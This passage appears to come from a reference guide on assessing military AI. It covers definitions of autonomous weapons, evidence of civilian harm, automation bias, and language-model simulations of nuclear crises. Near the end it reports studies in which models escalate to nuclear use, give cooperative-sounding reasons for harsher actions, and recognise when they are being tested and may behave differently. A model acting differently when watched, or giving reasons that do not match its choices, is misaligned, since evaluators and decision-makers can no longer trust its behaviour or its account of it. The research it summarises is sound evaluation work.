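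The ICRC and the Pentagon agree on this wording, although they disagree considerably about what should follow from it. Assessors can therefore use it without appearing to support either a ban or its opponents. The directive also clarifies that a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator supervises it and can override it.

Neither the ICRC's definition nor the Pentagon's mentions loss of life or identification, so both are broader, as written, than the GGE's. An automatic device that could only burn out the electronics of small drones would meet both definitions, but probably not the GGE's.

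### Five systems and five definitions

Suppose an assessor finds these systems in a navy's inventory:

1. A remotely piloted drone. The pilot chooses every target and fires.
2. A homing drone. The operator marks one vehicle on a screen, and the drone follows and hits it even if the radio link fails.
3. A loitering munition, which is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The operator sets the area and a description of military vehicles. The makers built it to kill their crews.
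4. An automatic gun that protects a ship. Once the crew has switched it on, it detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself.
5. Software that proposes targets to an officer, who approves or rejects each one.

The table applies five definitions to them. The third represents a type of proposal, based on primary function, that the GGE did not adopt. The fifth is a careless definition invented for comparison.

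| System | ICRC and US directive | GGE, September 2026 | Selects targets and is built mainly to kill people | British doctrine, 2017 | Steers itself to the target or fires by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | No | No | No | No | No |
| Homing drone | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Loitering munition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Automatic ship gun | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
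| Target-suggestion software | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **2** | **2** | **1** | **0** | **3** |

The same navy has between zero and three types of autonomous weapon, depending on the definition. The homing drone and the loitering munition may look almost identical on the launcher, but a person picked the homing drone's target. A US statement to the GGE, *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), similarly distinguished autonomous functions that help an operator strike a specific, intended target from weapons that select targets the operator had not expressly intended to hit. It treated technology that only informs decisions, such as the software, as a separate case.

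The ship's gun is the hardest to classify. Incoming missiles have no crew, so a definition based on primary function would not count the gun as lethal. The GGE's description depends instead on what a weapon is capable of, and the gun could presumably shoot down an aircraft with a pilot in it. Lundgren and Wood add that even a system that engages only objects can cause deaths, for example when debris falls on an inhabited area. They think this suggests the GGE's wording is far too broad. Under that wording, new rules could cover defensive systems that a navy expected the word "lethal" to exempt.

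Under a test of capability, a software update can also change the count. If the remotely piloted drone receives an update that lets it search for targets on its own, it counts as an autonomous weapon from then on, even if no pilot ever uses the new mode. This is reasonable in an inventory of what a navy could do, but misleading in a list of incidents.

Another US statement, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), raised this problem using the example of a missile that can select and engage enemy tanks. It asked whether people were concerned about the type of weapon or how someone uses it. A crew might fire such a missile at a tank they can see, or into a valley where they only expect to find tanks. An incident list should record these as two kinds of attack, even though an inventory should list only one kind of missile. Public sources often do not show which kind of attack took place because, as A News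 notes, they do not always establish how far a person was involved. An incident list therefore needs an "unknown" category, and the assessor should not divide those cases between the other two.

### Signs of a poor definition

The quickest way to test a definition is to apply it to weapons that have existed for decades. The fifth definition in the table covers the homing drone, but also every old guided missile that follows a target a person has marked. An assessor who used it would conclude that armies had "autonomous weapons" long before anyone worried about them, and could say little about what has changed since.

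A count of autonomous weapons can correctly include old ones. Lundgren and Wood point out that the common definition, used by the ICRC and the Pentagon, covers landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. An anti-radiation missile that attacks whichever radar is transmitting selects its own target, so it is hard to justify leaving it out. It makes sense to count these older weapons on a separate line, because otherwise a headline about thousands of autonomous weapons may be mostly about mines.

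Lundgren and Wood also point out that a propaganda chatbot that picks internet users and sends them messages "selects" and "engages" targets. A more serious problem is that a definition that covers only what a system *can* do may exclude one that has broken down. If a drone's recognition software fails and it dives into a crowd, an official could argue that the drone could no longer identify targets and so was not an autonomous weapon at the time. Statistics on autonomous weapon accidents would then omit the crash. Lundgren and Wood propose adding the words "if properly functioning", so that a faulty weapon is still classified by what it does when it works.

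A definition's omissions are harder to notice. The target-suggestion software is not an autonomous weapon under any of the five definitions, because a person approves each strike. But if the software proposes 90 targets an hour to one officer, the officer has 40 seconds for each. If the officer approves 89 of them, it is doubtful how much the approval adds, yet the number of autonomous attacks is still zero. The GGE's phrase about human intervention does not help, because the recorded explanation by in den Bosch dealt with capability and targets, not with how much thought an intervention requires.

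Reclassifying targeting software as a weapon would cause new problems, because radar screens and intelligence databases also help officers choose targets. It is better to count decision support separately and record how long officers took to decide, what information they saw and how often they rejected the software's suggestions. A ministry that asks only about autonomous weapons will not get these details, so whoever commissions the assessment should ask for them specifically.

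Lundgren and Wood recommend starting with a broad definition and adding terms to suit the purpose. An assessor can do much the same with a spreadsheet that records, for each system or attack, who chose the target, whether the target was a person or an object, how long and over what area the weapon searched, and how much time anyone had to approve or stop the strike. A reader who prefers another definition can then re-sort the rows and get a different total from the same evidence.

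## Assessing harm to civilians from battlefield evidence

The reports that cover armed forces agree on most of the ways AI could get civilians killed, but they say much less about how often it has done so. Armies rarely publish records of their strikes, so the reports rely mainly on law, psychology, civilian technology and what governments tell them.

*Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), comes closest to a conclusion. It finds "little empirical evidence" that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm. This finding does not show that the practice increases harm.

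The same report does claim, two pages earlier, that there is empirical evidence of "repeated failures" to meet the obligations of humanitarian law, including the misclassification of civilians. Its footnotes cite a 2021 legal chapter by one of the commissioners and a survey of national AI policies. These sources are weak support for a claim about what happened in combat, and the chapter predates both the full-scale war in Ukraine and the war in Gaza that began in 2023. GC REAIM also says it is established that autonomous weapons have a "war bias", but it cites an experiment on language models in simulated crises. Neither passage meets the commission's own rule against basing risks on unverified claims about what a system can do.

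The Secretary-General's report of June 2025 summarizes government opinion. Several states told him that AI could make fewer errors than people, but the summary doesn't give the number of states or the basis for their view. States also listed target selection errors among their concerns. In his own conclusions, Guterres accepts that AI could make operations more accurate, but says its reported uses in current wars raise concerns about human control and about fighting in densely populated areas. He does not name any of these wars.

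UNIDIR's 2025 report, by Persi Paoli and colleagues, explains how systems fail, mostly with hypothetical examples. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), also from UNIDIR, summarises five regional consultations, each with a tabletop exercise in which participants talked through an invented scenario. It is a good source on what officials worry about and would ask of a supplier, but it contains no battlefield data.

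The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has the most careful account of how decision support can go wrong, and also describes uses that could protect civilians. A public explainer by the ICRC says more bluntly that these technologies "often increase risks and cause significant harm". Testing whether this happens "often" would require comparing strikes planned with AI to strikes planned without it.

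### How a wrong target gets onto the list

Suppose an army uses software to find houses that an armed group has taken over. The software was trained on last year's drone footage, in which fighters drove pickup trucks and parked them behind walls. When the war starts, the fighters switch to bicycles and families fleeing the city load their belongings into pickups, but the software still searches for pickups. The ICRC warns that training data can quickly lose their value once fighting begins, because each side tries to act in ways the other does not expect. An enemy can also corrupt the data on purpose. Persi Paoli and colleagues add that a system that performs well in a desert may fail in snow, which matters when allies share software.

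Poor data lead to misidentification. Persi Paoli and colleagues give the example of software that mistakes ordinary men for a threat because it was trained elsewhere and is used in a place where carrying a gun is customary. Another system might class a civilian man as a combatant because most combatants in its data were men. These examples are plausible, but Persi Paoli and colleagues adapted them from experience with civilian AI, so an assessor should not cite them as incidents.

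One mistake can pass through several systems. For example, one program might place a suspect's phone in the wrong house. A second program estimates how many people live in that house, and a third chooses a bomb small enough to spare the neighbours. Even if the second and third programs work perfectly, the family in the wrong house still dies. Testing each program separately would not reveal the problem.

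### Why "90 per cent accurate" misleads

Suppose an army uses software to look for fighters among 1,000,000 people, 2 per cent of whom are fighters. The software flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else.

| | Fighters | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 98,000 | 116,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 882,000 | 884,000 |
| **Total** | **20,000** | **980,000** | **1,000,000** |

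Only 18,000 of the 116,000 flagged people, or about 16 per cent, are fighters. The other 84 per cent were flagged by mistake. Yet the supplier can truthfully advertise the software as 90 per cent accurate, because it classifies 900,000 of the 1,000,000 people correctly. Software that never flagged anybody would be 98 per cent accurate by the same measure.

The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of fighters in the population. There are 49 times as many other people as fighters, so a small error rate among them produces a large number of errors. This problem may not show up in a laboratory test. If the supplier tests the same software on 1,000 fighters and 1,000 others, the software flags 900 fighters and 100 others, so 90 per cent of the flagged people are fighters. The result is different in the war because the mix of people is different.

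Human review only partly corrects these errors. If officers remove half of the wrong names and keep every fighter, 67,000 people remain on the list, of whom 18,000 (27 per cent) are fighters. For 90 per cent of the flagged people to be fighters, the software would have to wrongly flag only about 0.2 per cent of non-fighters, instead of 10 per cent.

An assessor who hears an accuracy figure should ask what share of the people the software flagged were fighters when it was tested on a population like the one where the army will use it. The assessor should also ask who decided which people in the test were fighters. If those labels came from the same intelligence files that the software learned from, the test measures agreement with the files. Even a correct identification does not settle whether an attack is lawful, since a fighter may be wounded or trying to surrender.

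### Too little time to check

States told the Secretary-General that speed was a chief advantage of AI, but also listed the shorter time for decisions among its dangers. Speed can be either, depending on how a commander uses the time saved. If software cuts the preparation of a target from two hours to ten minutes, the staff could spend the other 110 minutes finding out who is in the building or preparing eleven more targets. The software's speed alone doesn't show which they did, so an assessor also needs to know how long officers spent on review.

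The ICRC calls the worst outcome a "human rubber stamp", a person who launches an attack based solely on the software's output. Under humanitarian law, an attacker should consider all the information reasonably available, but an officer with half a minute to decide cannot call a colleague, look at older footage or wait to see whether children come out of a building.

### Automation bias and the experiments on it

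Time pressure and automation bias make each other worse. The ICRC says that the bias is especially strong under stress. GC REAIM describes related effects, including anchoring, where a first estimate pulls later judgements towards it. If the software predicts four civilian deaths and a bus then stops outside the house, an officer may revise the figure to six when a fresh count would give fifteen. GC REAIM also describes a loss of skill among officers who have not made such estimates unaided for years.

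People can also trust a machine too little. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn of algorithm aversion, in which an operator ignores the software altogether. This could also kill civilians, for example if an officer dismisses a correct warning that a building is a school.

The psychological evidence is older than the current debate. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Volunteers with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that it failed to flag and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

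Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, came closer to a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice described as coming from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave in the same way, a one-day introductory course could make them more prone to the bias. But neither experiment tested trained targeting officers, and neither shows how often the bias leads to a wrongful strike.

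An accident in 2003 gives better evidence that such errors happen in war, although the victims were aircrew. An American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border and killed both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, and that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Its report also describes trust in the machine. The investigators had the battery's records and an ally's cooperation, which are seldom available to people investigating a strike on an enemy's city.

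A ministry can measure automation bias in its own staff by planting errors. Suppose officers review 200 proposed targets, including 20 that the assessor knows are wrong. If they reject 15 of the 20, they catch 75 per cent of the errors. If they also reject 9 of the 180 sound proposals, they lose 5 per cent of the valid targets. The assessor should repeat the test with different time limits, and with other officers who examine the same evidence without the software's recommendation. If the officers do well with ten minutes for each target but badly with 40 seconds, the ministry should change its staffing or limit the number of proposals before it blames the software.

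### Who answers for the strike

Unclear responsibility makes a mistake more likely to be repeated, though it does not cause the first one. Suppose software labels a bakery as an arms store and an officer approves a strike on it. The officer blames the software, the supplier blames the army's data, and the unit that collected the data says nobody told it how the data would be used. If nobody has to explain the error, the wrong label may stay in the training data.

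Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that military command assumes human intent and control at every level, and that AI may obscure both. They also note that how to hold companies liable remains an open question, since international law deals mainly with states and individuals. GC REAIM insists that people cannot transfer accountability to a machine. Applying that principle requires knowing what the software displayed, who saw it and what they could have checked. Persi Paoli and colleagues therefore want systems to leave a trail that investigators can follow.

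Software could make this easier, because a computer can store every image an officer opened and record how long it was open, far more than a paper map with a circle around the bakery shows. Some states told the Secretary-General that AI could help investigations into civilian casualties. Whether it does depends mostly on whether the army keeps the records and lets anyone see them, and armies are currently under little pressure to do so. A group of legal scholars quoted in the Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* (2025) called AI decision-support systems largely unregulated and under-scrutinised compared with autonomous weapons.

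### The case for using AI

A fair assessment compares AI with tired, frightened people rather than perfect ones, because people make terrible mistakes in war without AI. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending as if to attack. Everyone on the flight might have survived if the crew had trusted the computer more.

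Software can also help people take precautions that they would otherwise skip. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe tools that would use a weapon's blast radius, population density and the time of day to propose a less dangerous way to attack. The ICRC says some armies already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and argues that armed forces should also consider tools designed specifically to protect civilians. Such a tool might warn troops that a crowd has moved into an area, or recognise the red cross on a hospital roof. GC REAIM's examples also include finding safe corridors and delivering aid to places that people cannot reach.

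The most straightforward benefit of military robots is that they protect soldiers. A robot can defuse a bomb without an engineer standing next to it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could also help civilians, because a machine does not need to shoot first to save itself. A soldier at a checkpoint has seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb, but a robot could wait until the driver gets out.

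Good tools could do all this, but there is still little evidence that they have reduced civilian deaths. Such evidence would also be hard to collect. An army may use its best software in the most crowded cities, which would make the software look dangerous. Or it may loosen its rules on acceptable civilian deaths in the same month that it introduces the software, which would make the two effects hard to separate.

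More precise strikes can still kill more civilians in total. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes a month that kill an average of three civilians each, or 300 in all. New software cuts the average to one but also finds many more targets, so the army now carries out 400 strikes and kills 400 civilians. The supplier will quote the lower average and a human rights group the higher total, so an assessor needs both the harm per strike and the number of strikes.

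### Grading evidence from combat

It is well established that armies use AI in war. UNRIC's *A debate moves from fiction to reality* refers to documented military use in several conflicts over a single year, and *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025) cites reports from war zones. It is much harder to establish that a machine selected a particular target, or that its error killed a particular person. The grading scheme below was created for this reference, and no official body uses it.

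| Grade | Evidence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | Official record: a court file, an inquiry or an army's own logs | The body may protect itself, or rely on weaker sources |
| B | Physical remains: wreckage, memory chips, blast damage | They identify the weapon more easily than the mode it was in |
| C | Several independent witnesses | They see the explosion but not the software |
| D | Anonymous sources | Readers cannot check who they are or what they want |
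| E | The maker's claim | The maker wants to sell the product or avoid blame |

An assessor should grade three claims separately: that the system was used, that it chose the target itself, and that it harmed civilians. Good evidence for one does not establish the others. Even an official document should get a D on any point for which it repeats an anonymous source.

### Libya, 2020

The most quoted case comes from a United Nations (2021) report by a panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya. The report describes how forces of the Tripoli government, with Turkish support, drove back Khalifa Haftar's forces in 2020. It says that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" (a small Turkish attack drone) hunted down convoys and retreating troops. According to the report, the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator,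 which the panel calls "fire, forget and find".

The text does not establish that a machine decided on its own to kill someone, though many readers took this as the first such case. Because of the word "or", it is unclear which weapon attacked which convoy. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons were set up to do, not a particular attack. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the report does not say for certain that such systems killed anyone. The targets the report mentions were soldiers and their supplies, so an assessor cannot learn anything about civilian deaths from this case.

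Some of the confusion came from a misreading. A press article reproduced in an ICRC casebook says that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. In the United Nations report, those words come directly after a reference to the Pantsir S-1, an air defence system that Haftar's side used, and they describe the loss of Pantsirs. Anyone who quotes the press article therefore repeats its mistake of reporting destroyed missile launchers as dead soldiers.

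The panel's sources also varied in strength. A footnote in this part of the report lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, the panel's own analysis, policy papers and social media commentary. For another Turkish drone, the Anka, the panel gives a confidence level of over 80 per cent based on images of wreckage. In its two paragraphs about the autonomous weapons, the panel gives no such figure for how the weapons chose their targets.

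In the best-known reply, the drone's maker, STM, denied that the Kargu-2 could carry out autonomous strikes, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported. KPBS (2021) described the drone as able to operate both autonomously and manually. If so, finding one on the battlefield would not show which mode its operator had used. STM's denial is no better evidence than an advertisement, because by then the company had a reason to play down what its product could do.

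### Gaza, since 2023

The most detailed account of target-suggestion software is *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, by the journalist Yuval Abraham (+972 Magazine, 2024). Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The sources said the system sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers and people who shared a name with a militant.

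The Israeli army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The army thus confirmed that some such system exists, but disputed what it does and how carefully people check its output. Six sources who agree are stronger evidence than one, but they may have served in the same units and heard the same stories, and outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

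An officer approved each target, so Abraham's account is evidence about automation bias and haste, not about autonomous weapons. Abraham also attributes much of the harm to human policy. According to the officers, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant in the first weeks of the war, so even an error-free list of militants would not have protected their neighbours.

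Abraham's sources gave the system's accuracy as 90 per cent. The officers said that this figure came from checking several hundred people whom the system had already flagged, so it describes the share of flagged people who were linked to Hamas. The base-rate calculation, which would imply that 84 per cent of those listed were innocent, therefore does not apply. If the 90 per cent figure held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake, which is still a very large number of people to put at risk.

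### Ukraine

Most of the self-guiding drones reported from Ukraine are the homing drones described earlier, whose software steers them only over the last stretch to a target the pilot has picked. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that such guidance raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. This is some of the strongest evidence that AI makes weapons more precise, but it doesn't measure whether pilots choose their targets well.

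Claims that drones in Ukraine have chosen targets themselves rest on weaker evidence. In October 2023 New Scientist reported, based on information from the manufacturer, that the Ukrainian drone Saker Scout had carried out small-scale attacks on Russian forces without human oversight. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published the components of a Russian drone, the V2U, and said that it could search for and select targets by itself. The parts included a small Nvidia computer suited to recognising images. A computer in the wreckage shows that the drone could have run such software, but not that the drone chose its last target. Ukraine also has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as indiscriminate.

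### Sudan and Iran

In September 2025 a drone strike on a mosque in El Fasher, in western Sudan, killed more than 70 people. Local rescuers blamed the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group that was besieging the city. Witnesses and satellite images can establish that a strike took place and what it destroyed. But most drones have a pilot, so the strike should be recorded as civilian harm but not as an autonomous attack, unless further evidence shows that it was one.

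The Associated Press reported that Israel had used AI to sort through intelligence for its attack on Iran in June 2025. Its sources were current and former Israeli officials, some anonymous, who had reason to be proud of the operation. They said the AI supported decisions and people still selected the targets. An assessor cannot tell from the report whether the software made the strikes more or less harmful to civilians.

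| Case | System was used | Machine chose the target | Civilian harm through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, Kargu-2 | A | D | Not claimed |
| Gaza, Lavender | A for its existence, D for how officers used it | Not claimed | D |
| Ukraine, Saker Scout | E | E | Not claimed |
| Ukraine, V2U | B | B for the hardware, no grade for its use | Not claimed |
| Sudan, El Fasher | C for a drone, no grade for AI | Not claimed | Not claimed |
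| Iran, June 2025 | D | Not claimed | Not claimed |

A better grade in the middle column would usually require the weapon's own log, with the time of the last human command and the images its software classified. Wreckage may contain such a log if the memory chip survives the explosion. For its own weapons, an army can more simply require in the purchase contract that the system record this information and transmit it before impact wherever a link exists. Governments that want to know whether their own AI harms civilians could start with this requirement, since it would not depend on an enemy's cooperation or a journalist's source.

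## Assessing escalation and nuclear risk from simulations and experiments

AI has never helped to start a nuclear war, so there is no case to examine, and no government can stage one as a test. The closest evidence comes from a few false alarms. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. These incidents show how warning systems fail, but they are too few, and the technology is too old, to show how often AI would cause or prevent such a failure.

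Assessors therefore rely on arguments about mechanisms and on simulations in which people or language models play national leaders. The institutes' reports contain mostly arguments. The simulations come from universities, think tanks and companies.

### How AI could make a crisis worse

A missile fired from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes much less. Detecting it, confirming the attack and reaching the head of state all take some of that time. UNIDIR's 2025 report lists faster analysis among the benefits of military AI, and this could give a leader more time to think. But a general who believes the enemy's staff can now plan an attack in an hour instead of a day may ask for authority to respond sooner, which would cancel out the time saved.

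False warnings are a particular problem for software that learns from examples. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers have to train a warning system on test launches and simulations, and it may react badly to anything that resembles neither. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because the system was new and five missiles seemed too few for a first strike. An officer who had seen the software be right for ten years might have believed it because of automation bias.

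Governments also signal to each other through what their forces do, and autonomous systems make these signals harder to read. If an uncrewed boat enters another country's waters, the coastguard cannot tell whether an admiral sent it or its navigation failed. An admiral who did send it can also falsely claim that its navigation failed.

Two automated systems can escalate even when both work as designed. In 2011, two online booksellers used pricing programs that responded to each other's prices. One set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's, and the other set its price just below the first seller's. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, until a textbook on fly genetics cost more than $23 million. The sellers could correct the price, but if two air defence networks raised their alert levels in response to each other, their owners might not have time to intervene.

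Missiles on trucks and submarines deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them all. If AI could search satellite images and underwater recordings well enough to locate most of them, their owner might fear losing them in an attack and put them on higher alert or plan to launch them early. SIPRI's 2020 study *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, which Bruun and colleagues cite, warned that a rival's investment in AI might be enough to cause this fear, long before anyone knew whether the technology worked.

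Another argument is that leaders will use force more readily if none of their own soldiers can die, but using unmanned systems can also make restraint easier. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Calling off the strike would probably have been harder if the aircraft had carried a crew.

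### How AI could steady a crisis

The case for AI also rests on information. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises a common view in deterrence theory that the less each side knows about the other's capabilities and resolve, the harder it is to encourage restraint. Software that compared a satellite warning with radar data within seconds could have ended the 1979 alarm sooner. Software could also remind tired staff of innocent explanations for a troop movement.

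However, information that reassures one country can make another less secure. A satellite that lets a country confirm that a rival's missile truck is still in its garage also shows which garage to hit. Assessors therefore need to judge each application separately, because a tool that checks a country's own warnings for errors threatens nobody, but one that tracks another country's submarines might.

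AI can affect nuclear decisions without having the authority to launch weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the American plan for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a network that links sensors and commanders across the armed forces. AI would help organise and analyse the incoming information, and one of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications. If language models end up summarising a crisis for commanders, the options they recommend could influence what the commanders decide.

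### The experiments of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports 150 simulations, each with one language model governing eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Every day, the model chose each country's actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models 10 times in each of three opening situations: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

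All five models escalated, sometimes in sudden jumps, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack, and such attacks made up only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They made up about 7 per cent of the actions of a raw version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm.

The experiment's main measure, an escalation score, is easy to misread. It gives 4 points for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use, and subtracts 2 for de-escalation. Fifteen acts of posturing therefore count as much as one nuclear attack. In the calm world, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points without any violence. Llama 2 sometimes used nuclear weapons but averaged only 4.4, partly because it took far fewer actions of any kind. A minister who saw only the scores would wrongly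 conclude that Llama 2 was the safer adviser. Rivera and colleagues also report how often each model took each kind of action, which is more useful.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues put language models and national security experts through the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models were more or less aggressive depending on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion among the players or just state what the team would do. The models also failed to reproduce the effects of the players' backgrounds.

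Experiments in which a chatbot plays a president are poor evidence about drones that search for tanks, so they do little to support GC REAIM's claim of a "war bias" in autonomous weapons.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In the best-known experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers. In each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at once. Payne gave the 30 possible actions values from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with limited nuclear use at 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their values. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total.

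In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached 450 or higher. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, mostly through restraint, but won six of eight when the scenario had a deadline. An assessor who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it much more cautious than it was.

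Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, but that figure may include games in which no one used them. It covers games with actions at 450 or above, and two of those actions, at 850 and 950, only threaten a strategic strike. Payne records three cases in which a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

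A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, found a bigger problem in how the program imitated the confusion of war. It sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher, but never with a lower one. This happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those two cases and a series of limited strikes in the other. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in the third.

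The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. Conceding could not win anything under these rules, so it is less surprising that no model did. Some of the instructions encouraged escalation too. In one scenario, the models read that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction", and two of the three all-out wars took place in that scenario.

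Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, objected mainly to the conclusions others drew from Payne's work. In their view, wargames exist to study human judgement, so a game without people provides data only about the models. They suspect that the models escalate because the published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and because governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Their objection is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what a human president would do. It matters less to a ministry considering buying one of these models as an adviser, which needs to know how the model itself behaves.

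### Later experiments

The largest experiment so far points to much more restraint. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a named country. They asked every question five times and collected 380,560 answers. The models recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of the escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, which Rivera and colleagues list among the companies that build decision systems for the US government.

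GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so the choice of models cannot explain the whole difference. Part of it comes from what the researchers counted. Jensen and colleagues counted answers, while Payne counted games, which lasted about 16 turns on average and so contained about 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

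1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47, or 47 per cent.

The same behaviour can therefore look rare in one report and common in another. The LessWrong post makes a similar point about Payne's own data. By its reading, no model chose nuclear use or anything more extreme in over 11 per cent of its actions. The rest of the difference probably comes from Payne's rules and deadlines, and from opponents that retaliated.

Jensen and colleagues' more worrying result is that the models often answered the same question differently. All five answers to an escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some answers and something milder in others. An official who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be different. The models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised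 North Korea, but in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

Leo Keay used language models to study American nuclear strategy, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. His RUSI paper, *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, reports that over hundreds of runs, sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the regional war, and that this use usually stayed limited. Exercises with people led him to similar conclusions. However, he had given the model material that included lessons from wargames, so the two sets of results are not independent.

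*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four simulations, three about international tensions and one about a wildfire. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. All the models chose more severe actions in the second round, while their explanations stressed cooperation and stability. The tone of a model's reasoning is therefore an unreliable guide to its caution.

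| Experiment | Models | Size | People for comparison | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | 150 simulations | None | 0 to 0.2% of actions; about 7% for the raw model |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Several | Two-move crisis, 21 actions | Security experts | Not an option |
| Payne | 3 | 21 games | None | 95% of games at 450 or above, including some threats |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | 380,560 answers | None | Under 2% of escalation answers |
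| Solopova and colleagues | 6 | Four simulations | Students | Not reported |

### From the game to the world

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like about 76 to 89 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues say this could distort results in either direction, since a model might behave well because someone is watching or badly because a simulated attack hurts nobody. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models hardly change their behaviour when they say they are being tested. Neither result comes from simulated nuclear crises.

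Researchers could test whether framing changes a given model's advice by presenting the same crisis once as a game and once as an ordinary staff memo. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation, so their main results provide only one side of this comparison.

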